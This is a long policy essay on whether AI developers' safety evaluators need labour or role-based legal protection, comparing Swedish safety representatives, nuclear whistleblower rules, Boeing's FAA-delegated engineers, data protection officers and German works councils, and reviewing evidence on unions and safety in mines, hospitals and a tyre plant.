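There is no public evidence of a blacklist of AI safety staff, but technology companies have colluded over hiring before. In 2010 Google, Apple, Intel and three others settled a US government case about promises not to approach each other's employees, and four of them later agreed to pay workers $415 million. Those promises concerned competition for staff, not criticism, but they show that a small group of rivals can reach an understanding about hiring and keep it secret for years.

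A participant in the forum discussion *Unions for AI safety?* pointed out that when safety-minded people move to the developer that takes safety most seriously, fewer of them remain at the others. If that developer dismisses an evaluator, the remaining jobs at other developers are with companies the evaluator trusts less, where fewer colleagues would support an objection. Government institutes and non-profit testing groups are an alternative, but they usually pay much less.

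British employers must take reasonable care that the references they give are fair and accurate, but many large companies in both countries confirm only dates and job titles, so the more informative conversations about a candidate happen in private. An evaluator can hardly disprove a remark such as "very bright, but hard to work with", and may be unable to show a new employer their best work because the test results are confidential.

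Foreign staff have little time to find another job after a dismissal. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled employees, normally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The job search in the worked example took three months, so an evaluator in that position might have to leave the United States before finding work. The Supreme Court held in *Sure-Tan v. NLRB* (1984) that back pay does not build up while a worker has no legal right to be in the country and work there. That case involved undocumented workers, but the Board would probably apply it to an expired visa. Dismissing foreign staff, who have the most to lose, may therefore cost an employer the least. In Britain a sponsored worker usually has about 60 days as well, once the Home Office has shortened the visa.

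Shares tie staff to an employer even after they leave. Employees of a private company can often sell their shares only in sales that the company organises, and the company may decide who can take part and how much each person can sell. Stock options commonly expire about 90 days after someone leaves, and using them can mean paying a large sum for shares with no ready buyer.

OpenAI used its control over equity in this way until 2024. Under its exit documents, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. After the news site Vox revealed the terms that May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, removed the terms and released most former staff from their agreements. Before then, an evaluator with several million dollars at stake could reasonably have stayed silent. The lifelong non-disparagement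 clause at Google DeepMind in London caused similar worries, though it did not threaten shares.

### Are researchers too scarce to need the law?

In the November 2026 essay that proposed organising, Scott Alexander argued that AI researchers are so scarce that they hardly need labour law. If a developer fired them for organising, its rivals would hire them, and it would have harmed itself for nothing. On this view, the small size of an NLRB award matters little, because losing the researchers would hurt the developer more.

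The best evidence that staff can influence management without a union, ballot or tribunal comes from OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. Bayesian Investor's *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) cites the episode as a sign that staff at AI companies can have significant influence on management.

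The OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in 2023 unless Sam Altman was reinstated had three advantages that evaluators with doubts about a launch usually lack. Nearly all the staff agreed, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman's return protected the value of the shares they had been about to sell in a company-organised sale. A demand to delay a model would divide the staff and might lower the share price. The employees were also threatening the board, which had the formal power to overrule management on safety. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left as part of the settlement.

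Scarcity protects people whose departure would hurt the employer. A developer is hurt immediately when a leading researcher who designs training methods goes to a competitor, but losing an evaluator who keeps finding problems may speed up its next launch. The developer would still need someone to run the tests, for its own policies and for regulators, but it could hire a less experienced person or an outside firm. So Alexander's argument probably holds for the few star researchers but not for a mid-level evaluator on a visa.

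Safety staff do have some leverage, because few people know how to test a model for biological risks, and a developer whose safety staff all quit would face awkward questions from customers and recruits. But this leverage works only if they leave together and say why, and the unvested shares, visas and confidentiality terms all discourage that.

Employers that compete hard for technical staff still sometimes dismiss workers, as SpaceX did with eight engineers and Google did with dozens of employees. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine argue that technology workers have lost much of their individual bargaining power since 2022, when interest rates rose and employers became more hostile to activism. They are campaigners with a book on the subject, and they describe the whole industry, so their account does not settle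 how much power top AI researchers have. It better fits the ordinary engineers and evaluators who would make up most of a union. They also note that technology staff at the *New York Times* held a well-organised strike on Election Day but failed to disrupt the newspaper's operations.

Alexander's argument also depends on researchers staying scarce, but AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that employ them. Bayesian Investor expects that once AIs are as important to these companies as human workers, the AIs will find it harder than humans to gain leverage over management. Human staff could lose leverage at the same time, because a walkout by researchers does less damage if thousands of AI agents keep running experiments, and a model may be able to carry out most of the evaluators' tests.

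AI agents could instead strengthen the staff's position for a while. If a few people direct many agents, each person may be harder to replace than before. Someone also has to check whether the agents' safety tests can be trusted, and a developer would be unwise to leave that to the models under test. But nobody knows how long this would last, and an American union can need more than a year to get from an election to a first contract. Staff who relied only on being scarce would have nothing to enforce if that scarcity ended before they had a contract.

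## Have other industries given technical staff a protected say over safety?

Several industries have given technical staff a protected say over safety, usually through safety or data laws rather than bargaining law. In Sweden, a safety representative can stop dangerous work immediately. Boeing engineers who approve designs on the government's behalf can refuse to approve one. A data protection officer in Europe can only advise, but is hard to dismiss. These protections apply whether or not the person is prominent in their field.

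### Swedish safety representatives

Under *The Swedish Work Environment Act*, a workplace with five or more regular employees must have a safety representative. A local union that has a collective agreement with the employer appoints the representative. If there is no such union, the employees choose one. Representatives take part in planning new equipment and working methods, and may see the documents they need for the role.

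Swedish safety representatives gained their strongest power in 1974, according to Kjellberg (2019). If a task puts an employee's life or health in immediate and serious danger and the employer does not fix the problem at once, the representative can order the work to stop. An employer that disagrees calls the regulator, Arbetsmiljöverket, which normally inspects the workplace that day or the next (Arbetsmiljöverket, *Suspension of work by safety representatives*). The stoppage lasts until the regulator decides whether to prohibit the work or let it resume. Either side can then appeal the decision to an administrative court.

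So the employer bears the cost of the delay while the two sides argue. At AI developers, by contrast, a release usually goes ahead on schedule unless the objectors persuade someone to delay it.

Swedish employers may not hinder representatives or give them worse conditions because of the role. When representatives step down, they are entitled to the conditions they would have had if they had never held the role. An employer that breaks these rules owes compensation, which can cover more than financial loss, whereas American back pay covers only lost earnings and benefits. Representatives are also not liable for losses that a stop causes, and the Act's wording does not make this depend on whether the regulator agrees with them.

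Contested stops are rare, which may reassure an employer who fears that staff would use such a power constantly. Arbetsmiljöverket handled 112 stops in 2025, up from 76 the year before and the most in at least five years. It carried out 51 inspections. In many of the other cases, the two sides found their own solution or the regulator decided from documents and telephone calls. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and problems with the indoor environment. Union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024) total about 96,000 representatives, or roughly one contested stop a year for every 860 of them. The count excludes stops that the employer accepts, because nobody has to report them.

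Representatives much more often used a milder power, asking the regulator to step in after an employer had not dealt satisfactorily with a request for safety measures. They did this 469 times in 2025.

The low number of stops could mean that employers fix most dangers when a representative raises them, or that representatives are afraid. In the focus groups behind the 2024 report, union participants described people who turned down the role because they lacked time or feared falling out with their manager. The employers' groups thought most representatives had enough time. In a survey by the transport workers' union, Transport (2025), 18 per cent of representatives said they had been hindered in their work and another 15 per cent said this sometimes happened.

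This arrangement would be hard to copy for model releases, mainly because the danger must be to people at work. Stopping work in a school where staff face violence may also protect the pupils, but the justification is the danger to staff. LO (2024), the Swedish trade union confederation, wants representatives to be able to stop work wherever in the business a risk arises, with an assessment of the whole production chain. Even that would fall far short of letting an evaluator stop a launch because of what a customer might do with the model.

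The ILO's Convention No. 155 gives workers less power. If workers leave a situation of imminent and serious danger, their employer may not make them return while the danger lasts. But the convention does not let anyone order colleagues to stop work, and it does not require an inspector to settle a dispute about the danger by the next day.

### Nuclear engineers and the regulator's own dissenters

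American nuclear law does take account of danger to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and its rule 10 CFR 50.7 forbids licence holders, applicants and their contractors to punish employees for certain "protected activities". Punishment includes dismissal and changes to pay or conditions, according to *Employee protection* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations. The activities must generally relate to enforcing a requirement under nuclear energy law. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-08* (1984) gives the example of telling the NRC about possible violations. The underlying statute also covers employees who raise a violation with their employer, or who refuse to do something unlawful after explaining why it is unlawful.

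An engineer at a nuclear plant who reports a violation is protected even when acting alone and when the report isn't about working conditions. The two women in the *Orchard Park* case, who lost because they had called a hotline out of concern for their patients, would have done better under a similar rule.

Two agencies deal with retaliation. The Department of Labor can order the employer to reinstate the engineer and pay compensation. The engineer has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway, a heavier burden than under the NLRA. The NRC can fine the company or act against its licence. But an employer may still discipline someone for legitimate reasons, as the NRC says in a parallel rule.

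The licence gives the NRC much more leverage than a fine would. In 1996, after engineers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut had complained of retaliation, the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an independent body to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The plant's reactors were shut down at the time, and the owner needed the agency's permission to restart them.

A more recent case is less encouraging. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), a letter of 13 October to the owner of a Michigan plant that is preparing to restart, reports that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns. But inspectors found signs that people in the supply chain and quality assurance departments hesitated to do so for fear of retaliation. The plant's leaders had information about the problem, but the steps they took had not solved it. Quality assurance staff, who check other people's work, are the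 plant's nearest equivalent to evaluators. The NRC found no violations and expected no effect on the restart, because the plant had other safeguards such as independent verification.

Nobody regularly interviews AI developers' evaluators to find out whether they are afraid to raise safety concerns. But even a good inspection programme would need rules to enforce. Nuclear engineers can point to detailed requirements that a plant has broken, but an AI rule modelled on 10 CFR 50.7 would protect safety staff only when they raised issues that AI safety law covered.

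The NRC also has two procedures for handling dissent among its own experts. One is for staff who disagree with a document still under review, and the other, called a "differing professional opinion", is for those who disagree with an established position. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on the second procedure, any employee or contractor may file an opinion. The person who files it helps set up a panel of knowledgeable colleagues, who review it and make recommendations. A senior manager then decides and must explain the decision in writing. The employee can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The directive forbids reprisals.

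Filing an opinion does not suspend the decision it challenges, though senior officials are supposed to act if the matter looks urgent for public safety. The agency's managers make the final decision, but the procedure guarantees the dissenter a reasoned answer from someone above their own boss.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year at most, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC aimed to answer a differing professional opinion within 135 business days but did not always do so. In March 2026 it cut that target to between 11 and 21 business days, and the target for documents under review to between 11 and 15. Two trials of the faster procedure took 7.5 business days on average. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it.

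A procedure that takes half a year would be too slow to use before a model launch, but one that takes two weeks might fit. The reform also has a risk, because the NRC now ranks each dissent by its importance for safety before deciding how much effort to spend on it, and technical disagreements are often about how important an issue is for safety. If an evaluator thinks a failed test is serious and their manager thinks it is minor, the evaluator could lose the argument when the dissent is ranked.

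Written dissents can also be useful to outsiders. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the NRC for every dissent its staff had filed against the agency's current overhaul of its rules, and for management's replies. Congress would have much less to ask for if those experts had only complained in meetings.

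### Boeing engineers who sign for the government

Aviation has the closest existing equivalent to a say over releases. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before airlines can fly it, but it does not have enough engineers to check every part. So it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, called "unit members", to check designs and aircraft against its rules. When a unit member approves a design, that counts as the FAA's own approval. A unit member who thinks the design breaks the rules can refuse to sign.

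Boeing pays and promotes these engineers. A system that the FAA adopted in 2005 also let the company select them. Previously, the agency had appointed engineers individually and dealt with them directly. The risks became clear after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a faulty sensor had triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

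In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published its investigation, for which it had obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the responding engineers who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that some of these engineers knew about a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software and judged the result catastrophic, but they had not told the FAA. The engineers had the authority to raise the problem, but some of them may have seen it much as their employer did.

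Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each unit member whom a maker of large airliners selects, and assign its own staff to advise them. A supervisor who interferes with a unit member's work can face a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment and threats meant to influence the engineer's judgement. It also includes giving the engineer other duties that conflict with the certification work. An AI evaluator who also has to help ship the product would face a similar, subtler form of pressure.

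The law has not ended the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised the work in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of violations. In one of them, according to the agency, an employee pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member believed did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule.

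Many of the engineers belong to a union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA). It negotiates over pay and conditions and has no vote on whether an aircraft is safe, but it can help someone in its bargaining unit who gets into trouble for objecting. In 2022, according to SPEEA, two engineers acting for the FAA insisted that Boeing redo some of its analysis for the 777 and 787, and then received poor performance reviews. Boeing investigated and said it found no evidence of retaliation. Aviation law protected the engineers' judgement, but SPEEA used labour law to seek Boeing's investigation report, filing a charge with the NLRB when the company would not hand it over.

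Certification powers can also strengthen a union. When SPEEA struck for 40 days in 2000 over pay and benefits, Boeing struggled to deliver aircraft, partly because the strikers included people whose approval the FAA required.

### Data protection officers

Data protection officers have the least power of the staff described in this section but some of the best protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies to appoint one, as well as companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. Under Article 38, the employer must involve the officer early in any matter that concerns personal data, provide the necessary resources, and give no instructions on how to do the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing that job.

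The officer advises and monitors but cannot veto a project. A company must consult the national data protection authority before using data in a way that would still be very risky after it had done what it could to reduce the risk. The authority can forbid the plan, and the officer is its contact inside the company.

An employer barred from dismissing people for doing their job can still give another reason, such as restructuring. The German company Leistritz hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018, made them its data protection officer in February, and gave them a dismissal notice in July because it was outsourcing legal and data protection work. German law is stricter than the GDPR. An employer required to have a data protection officer can dismiss that person only for just cause, which here means a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and the protection lasts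 for a year after the role ends. The German courts held that restructuring was not such a reason.

In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state may protect data protection officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work, provided the national rule does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule would undermine them if it forced a company to keep an officer who was no longer qualified or was not doing the job properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then confirmed that Leistritz's dismissal of its officer was void.

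This kind of protection would help AI safety staff whose employer breaks up their team in a reorganisation, because under a rule like the German one the employer's motive would hardly matter. But the employer would lose flexibility, and might have to keep paying for a post it has good reason to abolish.

The protection does not guarantee influence. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published a review of more than 17,000 questionnaire responses. It found that many data protection officers had reasonable working conditions, but others lacked time and resources, had a second job that conflicted with the role, or did not report to top management. Employers also choose their officers, so a company can pick someone who is unlikely to object.

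In another German case, the company X-FAB Dresden removed its data protection officer, who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that such officers have a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how to process personal data. The Federal Labour Court then held that one person could not normally hold both positions. A developer might raise a similar objection to a safety officer who both judged whether a model was safe and bargained for the staff who had tested it.

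### German works councils

Employees can elect a works council at any German workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is legally separate from the unions, although union members often sit on it, and it does not represent senior executives. It may not call a strike, but the Works Constitution Act gives it rights that are stronger on some subjects than on others.

Employee representatives have the weakest rights over product decisions. A company with more than 100 permanent employees must have an economic committee appointed by the works council. Management must inform the committee in good time about matters such as production and investment plans, and discuss them with it. A major model launch would probably count, but management can withhold information if sharing it would endanger business secrets.

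The employer must consult the council when planning new technical systems or working methods, and since 2021 the Act has expressly included the use of AI. If the council has to assess an AI system, it can call in an expert at the employer's expense. That would help safety staff in a dispute over automating their tests.

The employer needs the council's consent on a third group of subjects, which includes overtime, the timing of working hours, the principles of bonus schemes, health protection, and technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's ruling replaces their agreement. A developer that needed its German evaluators to work the weekend before a launch would need the council's consent, and a court could stop it from ordering the overtime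 without that consent. Management would still decide on the launch itself, and could postpone it, do less testing, or have the work done in another country.

Works councils' rights over AI also have gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT. The employees used their own accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see the data and the rule on monitoring technology did not apply.

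An employer can dismiss council members only for just cause during their term and for a year afterwards, except in cases such as the closure of the workplace. During the term, the employer also needs the consent of the council or a court. Obstructing a council is a crime. But fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces have a council. Those that do are mostly larger, and they employ around two fifths of private-sector staff.

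### Protecting an activity and protecting a role

Bargaining law protects an activity, such as signing a joint letter about working conditions. The nuclear rule protects the activity of raising a concern about nuclear safety, even when someone does it alone. The other four arrangements protect people because they hold a particular role. The law also protects the professional judgement of unit members and data protection officers from pressure by their employer.

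| Arrangement | Who chooses the person | What the person can hold up | Does danger to the public count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish safety representative | A union or the employees | Dangerous work, until the regulator decides | No |
| Nuclear plant employee who reports a concern | Nobody, since the rule covers all employees | Only their own part in unlawful work | Yes, if it concerns nuclear safety rules |
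| Boeing unit member | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | Approval of a design or aircraft | Yes |
| Data protection officer | The employer | Nothing directly | Yes, as far as personal data are concerned |
| German works council member | The employees | Overtime and some other working conditions, together with the council | Not as a separate ground |

Protecting a role suits safety staff in ways that bargaining law does not. It works as well for one person as for fifty. The role can exist for the public's benefit, so its holder can raise a worry about biological weapons without presenting it as a complaint about working conditions. Staff with power over a release can lose the NLRA's protection, whereas Boeing unit members are protected because they have that kind of power. An officer such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could have the job security of a data protection officer.

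But a protected role protects only the person who holds it. Safety officers depend on evaluators to tell them about failed tests, and the evaluators could still fear for their jobs. The employer often selects the holder and may prefer someone agreeable. The Boeing engineers' silence about the simulator test suggests that formal independence is not enough if the holder shares the company's assumptions. A union or an elected body can reduce this problem by choosing the person, as in Sweden, or by defending whoever refuses to sign, as SPEEA does.

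Most of these roles also depend on a regulator. A Swedish representative's order to stop work stays in force because an inspector will soon decide whether the representative is right, and a Boeing engineer's signature matters because the aircraft needs the FAA's certificate. American law generally lets a developer release a model without a similar certificate. The EU's AI Act comes closer because it lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but it does not require an employee's approval before release.

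Works councils are a partial exception, because a conciliation committee with a neutral chair settles their disputes over working conditions. A developer and its staff could set up something similar without waiting for a regulator. They would need a chair who could judge the evidence quickly. An inspector can often see within an hour that a machine has no guard, but experts may disagree for weeks about whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

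## Would organised staff make releases safer for the public?

Unions have probably made coal mines safer for miners and some hospitals safer for patients, but strikes and bitter labour disputes have put the public at risk. Whether organised staff would make AI releases safer depends on which of these cases their bargaining resembles and on how much caution the staff want.

### Miners protecting themselves

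The most detailed evidence on workers' own safety comes from American coal mines. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines using government records on about 2,600 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. She adjusted for factors such as each mine's size, age, location, productivity and past safety record. Her main estimates differ sharply by type of injury.

| Type of injury | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines | How easily it goes unreported |
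|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer | Hardly ever |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and burns, including deaths | 24% fewer | Seldom |
| All injuries | 15% more | Fairly easily |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as those from repeated movements | 35% more | Most easily |

The most likely explanation is that union mines had fewer serious accidents but their miners reported more of the minor ones. Non-union miners may not report accidents because they fear their employer, and some union miners may exaggerate. The true reduction in deaths could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 83 per cent.

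The miners' union had safety committees that inspected mines and accompanied government inspectors. The union's contract with an association of mine operators also let the committees shut a dangerous section in extreme cases. So a union has won something like a veto through bargaining, though over its members' own workplace.

Morantz could not rule out other differences between union and non-union mines, such as the age of the miners. Few mines gained or lost a union during the period, and those that did were often going through economic upheaval, so she could have learned little by comparing the same mine before and after. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s had mostly found no safety benefit from unions, or more injuries at union mines, although reporting was poor then and strikes were frequent. In the smaller half of the mines, she found no clear reduction in traumatic injuries. She suggests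 that unions at small mines may struggle to keep a safety committee going, and a group of a dozen AI evaluators might have the same difficulty.

Miners also have a personal reason to care about safety, because a roof fall could kill them. The coal study is good evidence that a union can enforce safety when its members want it for themselves, but it provides little evidence about whether members would give up anything to protect strangers.

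### Nurses protecting patients

Nurses are a closer comparison, because patients bear most of the risk when hospital care is poor. *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality* (Ash and Seago, 2004) found that heart-attack mortality was 5.5 per cent lower in Californian hospitals with unionised registered nurses, after adjusting for differences in patients and hospitals. The abstract of *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, a working paper on the same research, reports an average death rate of 14.6 per cent and a difference of 0.8 percentage points, which is roughly one fewer death for every 125 heart-attack patients.

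But the study compared different hospitals at one point in time, and better hospitals may be more likely to have a union. The result held when the researchers tried to correct for this. Still, when Seago and Ash (2000) presented an early version of the study, they said they were not ready to recommend that all hospital nurses unionise.

*Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2014) had a stronger design because it followed hospitals over time. It compared 39 Californian hospitals where nurses had voted for a union with 11 where they had voted against one. The 13 measures included deaths in hospital and complications such as pneumonia and wound infections. The two groups had followed similar trends before the votes, but afterwards the union hospitals did better on 12 of the 13 measures. The average improvement was modest, at about 6 per cent of a standard deviation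 (a measure of how widely hospitals differ). The comparison group of 11 hospitals was also small.

The largest improvement came in the year of the vote. First contracts often take more than a year to negotiate, so contract terms probably can't explain all of it. Nurses may have spoken up more once they had a union behind them, or managers may have started to listen. If either explanation is right, safety staff might benefit from union recognition even before they agree any contract terms on testing.

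Research on nursing homes is less encouraging. Aaron Sojourner and colleagues compared homes where a union had narrowly won a vote with homes where it had narrowly lost, which comes close to a randomised experiment. After a union win, nurse's aides worked 16 per cent fewer hours per resident, according to the Carlson School of Management's *A Fresh—and Data-Driven—Look at the Effects of Unionization*, but the researchers found no change in the quality of care.

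*Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes* (Olson, Rajgopal and Bai, 2022) examined 14,380 American nursing homes. Covid-19 deaths equalled 10.2 per cent of the average number of occupied beds in the typical union home and 10.7 per cent in the typical non-union home, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two earlier studies had found fewer deaths in union homes, but they counted a home as unionised if even one employee, such as a janitor, was affiliated with a union. Olson and colleagues required a union contract, though they had to match homes to contracts by name and probably missed some.

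Abraham-Aggarwal, Díaz-Linhart and colleagues review this research in *Collective voices, healthier outcomes* (2026) and conclude that unions generally help patients, though they acknowledge that the studies are few and limited in scope. Their conclusion seems fair for hospitals but generous for nursing homes.

Ash, Seago and Spetz (2014) argue in *What do Health Care Unions do?* that nurses' unions can help patients because "health workers' working conditions are patients' care conditions". When nurses win a limit on the number of patients each of them cares for, their shifts are easier and patients get more attention. They add that protection from arbitrary dismissal makes it safer for nurses to challenge doctors and administrators.

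Both arguments apply to evaluators up to a point. More time to test a model makes their job easier and makes them more likely to find a dangerous flaw. But their interests and the public's diverge once testing is finished. Even if evaluators have reasonable hours, good pay and a complete set of results, the company can still release a model that failed its tests. Good nursing usually helps the patient straight away, whereas good testing protects the public only if management acts on the results.

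### When labour relations break down

Strikes are the clearest way organised staff can harm the people they serve. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) examines nurses' strikes in New York State. Among patients admitted during a strike, deaths in hospital rose by 18.3 per cent and readmissions within 30 days by 5.7 per cent. A little under 2 per cent of patients normally died within ten days of admission, so the increase in deaths is roughly one for every 300 people admitted.

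Gruber and Kleiner reached this result in a 2010 working paper by studying 50 strikes at 43 facilities. They compared each hospital with others nearby and with itself at other times of the year. Care had not been getting worse before the strikes, and the patients admitted during them were not noticeably sicker. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better than those that didn't. The researchers could not track deaths after discharge, so some of the increase in deaths may reflect people dying sooner rather than more people dying.

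Dube and colleagues point out that strike days are a tiny part of a unionised nurse's working life, so a union could still help patients overall. The effects of strikes also vary, and the 2026 review cites a study of doctors' strikes in Britain that found no overall effect on hospital deaths.

Hospitals usually keep admitting patients during a strike. An AI developer could similarly go ahead with a launch while its evaluators were on strike, with managers or an outside firm doing the testing. The public would then get a model tested by people who knew it less well. If the company instead waited for the evaluators to return, a strike over an unreleased model would endanger nobody outside the company. But models already in use need staff to watch for misuse and fix safeguards that fail, and a responsible union would keep those staff at work.

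A dispute can also damage the product without stopping production. In 1994 the tyre maker Bridgestone/Firestone asked its American workers to accept 12-hour rotating shifts and 30 per cent lower pay for new hires. Workers at several sites, including a factory in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike that July. The company brought in replacements, and the two sides did not agree on a contract until December 1996. In August 2000 Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres. US regulators linked the Firestone tyres under investigation to 271 deaths.

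*Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations* (Krueger and Mas, 2002; final version 2004) compared tyres made at Decatur during the dispute with those from other years and other factories. Compensation claims, complaints to the regulator and Firestone's engineering tests all showed more failures among the tyres made during the dispute. Gruber and Kleiner summarise the result as a tenfold increase in the likelihood of a defect. *Econ-Atrocity Bulletins*, a series of economics commentaries, reports Krueger and Mas's estimate that these tyres caused at least 40 deaths.

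Inexperienced replacements caused only some of the defects. Defects were especially common in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and the regular workers were still on the job, and again around the end of 1995, when returning strikers worked beside their replacements. Krueger and Mas warn against generalising from one company in an unusual period, but the timing suggests that people who feel badly treated do worse work, even if they don't intend any harm.

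This matters for safety testing because managers can't easily see how hard an evaluator has looked for a flaw. A resentful evaluator may run every required test but not look into an odd result that nobody asked about. The Decatur workers already had a union before the dispute, so the tyre study is evidence against hostile labour relations, whichever side causes them, and not against unions as such. A developer that fights its safety staff over recognition could end up with worse testing than if it had recognised the union at once or never faced a union drive.

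### What AI staff have used their influence for

The gains in the coal and hospital studies came where workers probably already wanted safer conditions. AI staff may not want slower releases, and the one time they used overwhelming collective power, they used it for a different purpose.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. In a letter, nearly all the staff demanded that the directors resign and threatened to leave unless Altman returned. They accused the directors of incompetence and of having told management that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led the Superalignment team and had voted for the dismissal as a director, also signed the letter.

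OpenAI's board had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of investors' returns, and the staff helped to remove most of the directors who had tried to use the board's power. So AI staff may use their own power against the people meant to restrain the company. The dispute was not about a particular release, though, and many who signed may have thought that the board had acted carelessly, or that moving the whole staff to Microsoft would also be bad for safety.

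The petitions of 2026 suggest the opposite, but only a small share of the companies' staff signed them. The July petition on the pace of AI development contained no demands on employers. The Google employees' letter against the Pentagon deal and the later demands of DeepMind's London staff concerned military uses rather than whether a model had passed its tests.

Political donations are more informative in one respect, because they cost the donor money. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, draws on federal records from January 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $50 million to two political networks, one of which spent $6 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had championed an AI safety law in New York. Sixteen OpenAI employees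 gave Bores a total of $86,000. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules.

Anthropic's staff and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, donated to the same political side. Forty-five employees gave Bores $254,000, and five gave $2.2 million to a group that backs AI safety rules, more than twice what Amodei gave it. At Google DeepMind, one engineer gave $250,000 of the roughly $320,000 that staff donated to federal races.

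The employees who donate to influence AI policy lean strongly towards regulation, but there are very few of them. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, described them to Mission Local as "a subset of workers that have strong political opinions", with money and presumably secure jobs. Donors may also want laws that bind every company without wanting their own employer to delay a launch alone. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left DeepMind in July, said he donated partly because no US law requires developers to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents.

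Surveys suggest that AI researchers disagree about how fast the field should move. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023, about a third preferred slower progress and slightly more preferred faster progress. Most respondents did not work at leading developers, and the survey is old by the field's standards. A confidential survey of a developer's staff would be more useful if it asked about a real choice, such as whether they would accept a four-week delay to finish testing if it reduced their bonus by a tenth. An organising committee could run such a survey before deciding what to demand.

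### Shares and majority votes

Many employees of AI developers own shares, so they gain financially if their company stays ahead. The size of this incentive depends on how much a delay would lower the company's value. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and an employee owns $2 million of its shares. If a two-week delay costs the company $1 billion and nothing else changes, the employee's shares lose 0.1 per cent of their value, or $2,000. That is probably not enough to make a worried engineer vote for an unsafe launch. But if the delay lets a rival take the lead and the company loses 10 per cent of its value, the employee loses $200,000.

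Share ownership should therefore matter less for short, routine testing periods than for an open-ended pause. The staff's reaction in 2023 fits this, because the company's collapse would have cost them far more than any late launch.

The second worry is that safety staff would be a minority in any union large enough to have much leverage. Ash and colleagues note a similar problem among registered nurses, who can feel their power diluted when a union negotiates for all kinds of hospital workers together. A unit of safety staff alone would avoid this but would have less leverage.

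A minority can still win terms it cares about, because unions combine demands from different groups. Engineers who want better pay for being on call may support a minimum testing period if evaluators support the on-call pay in return. This works for modest demands, but it is likely to fail if the evaluators' demand threatens the value of everyone's shares, or if management offers the majority a generous bonus to drop it.

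### Losing ground to a rival

Suppose two developers are roughly level, and only one has agreed with its staff to test every major model for an extra month. Customers may move to the other company, and investors and researchers may follow. If that company is also more careless, people end up using riskier models than before. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Union coal mines had fewer deaths, but their share of active underground mines still fell from 18.4 per cent in 1993 to 8.9 per cent in 2010. This is only a mild warning, because unions were declining across most American industries and the cost of safety may have had nothing to do with the fall.

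This objection applies to any caution that rivals don't share, including management's own, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026. Customers may also value a model that fails less often. A delay of a few days would rarely decide a race between companies that release new models every few months.

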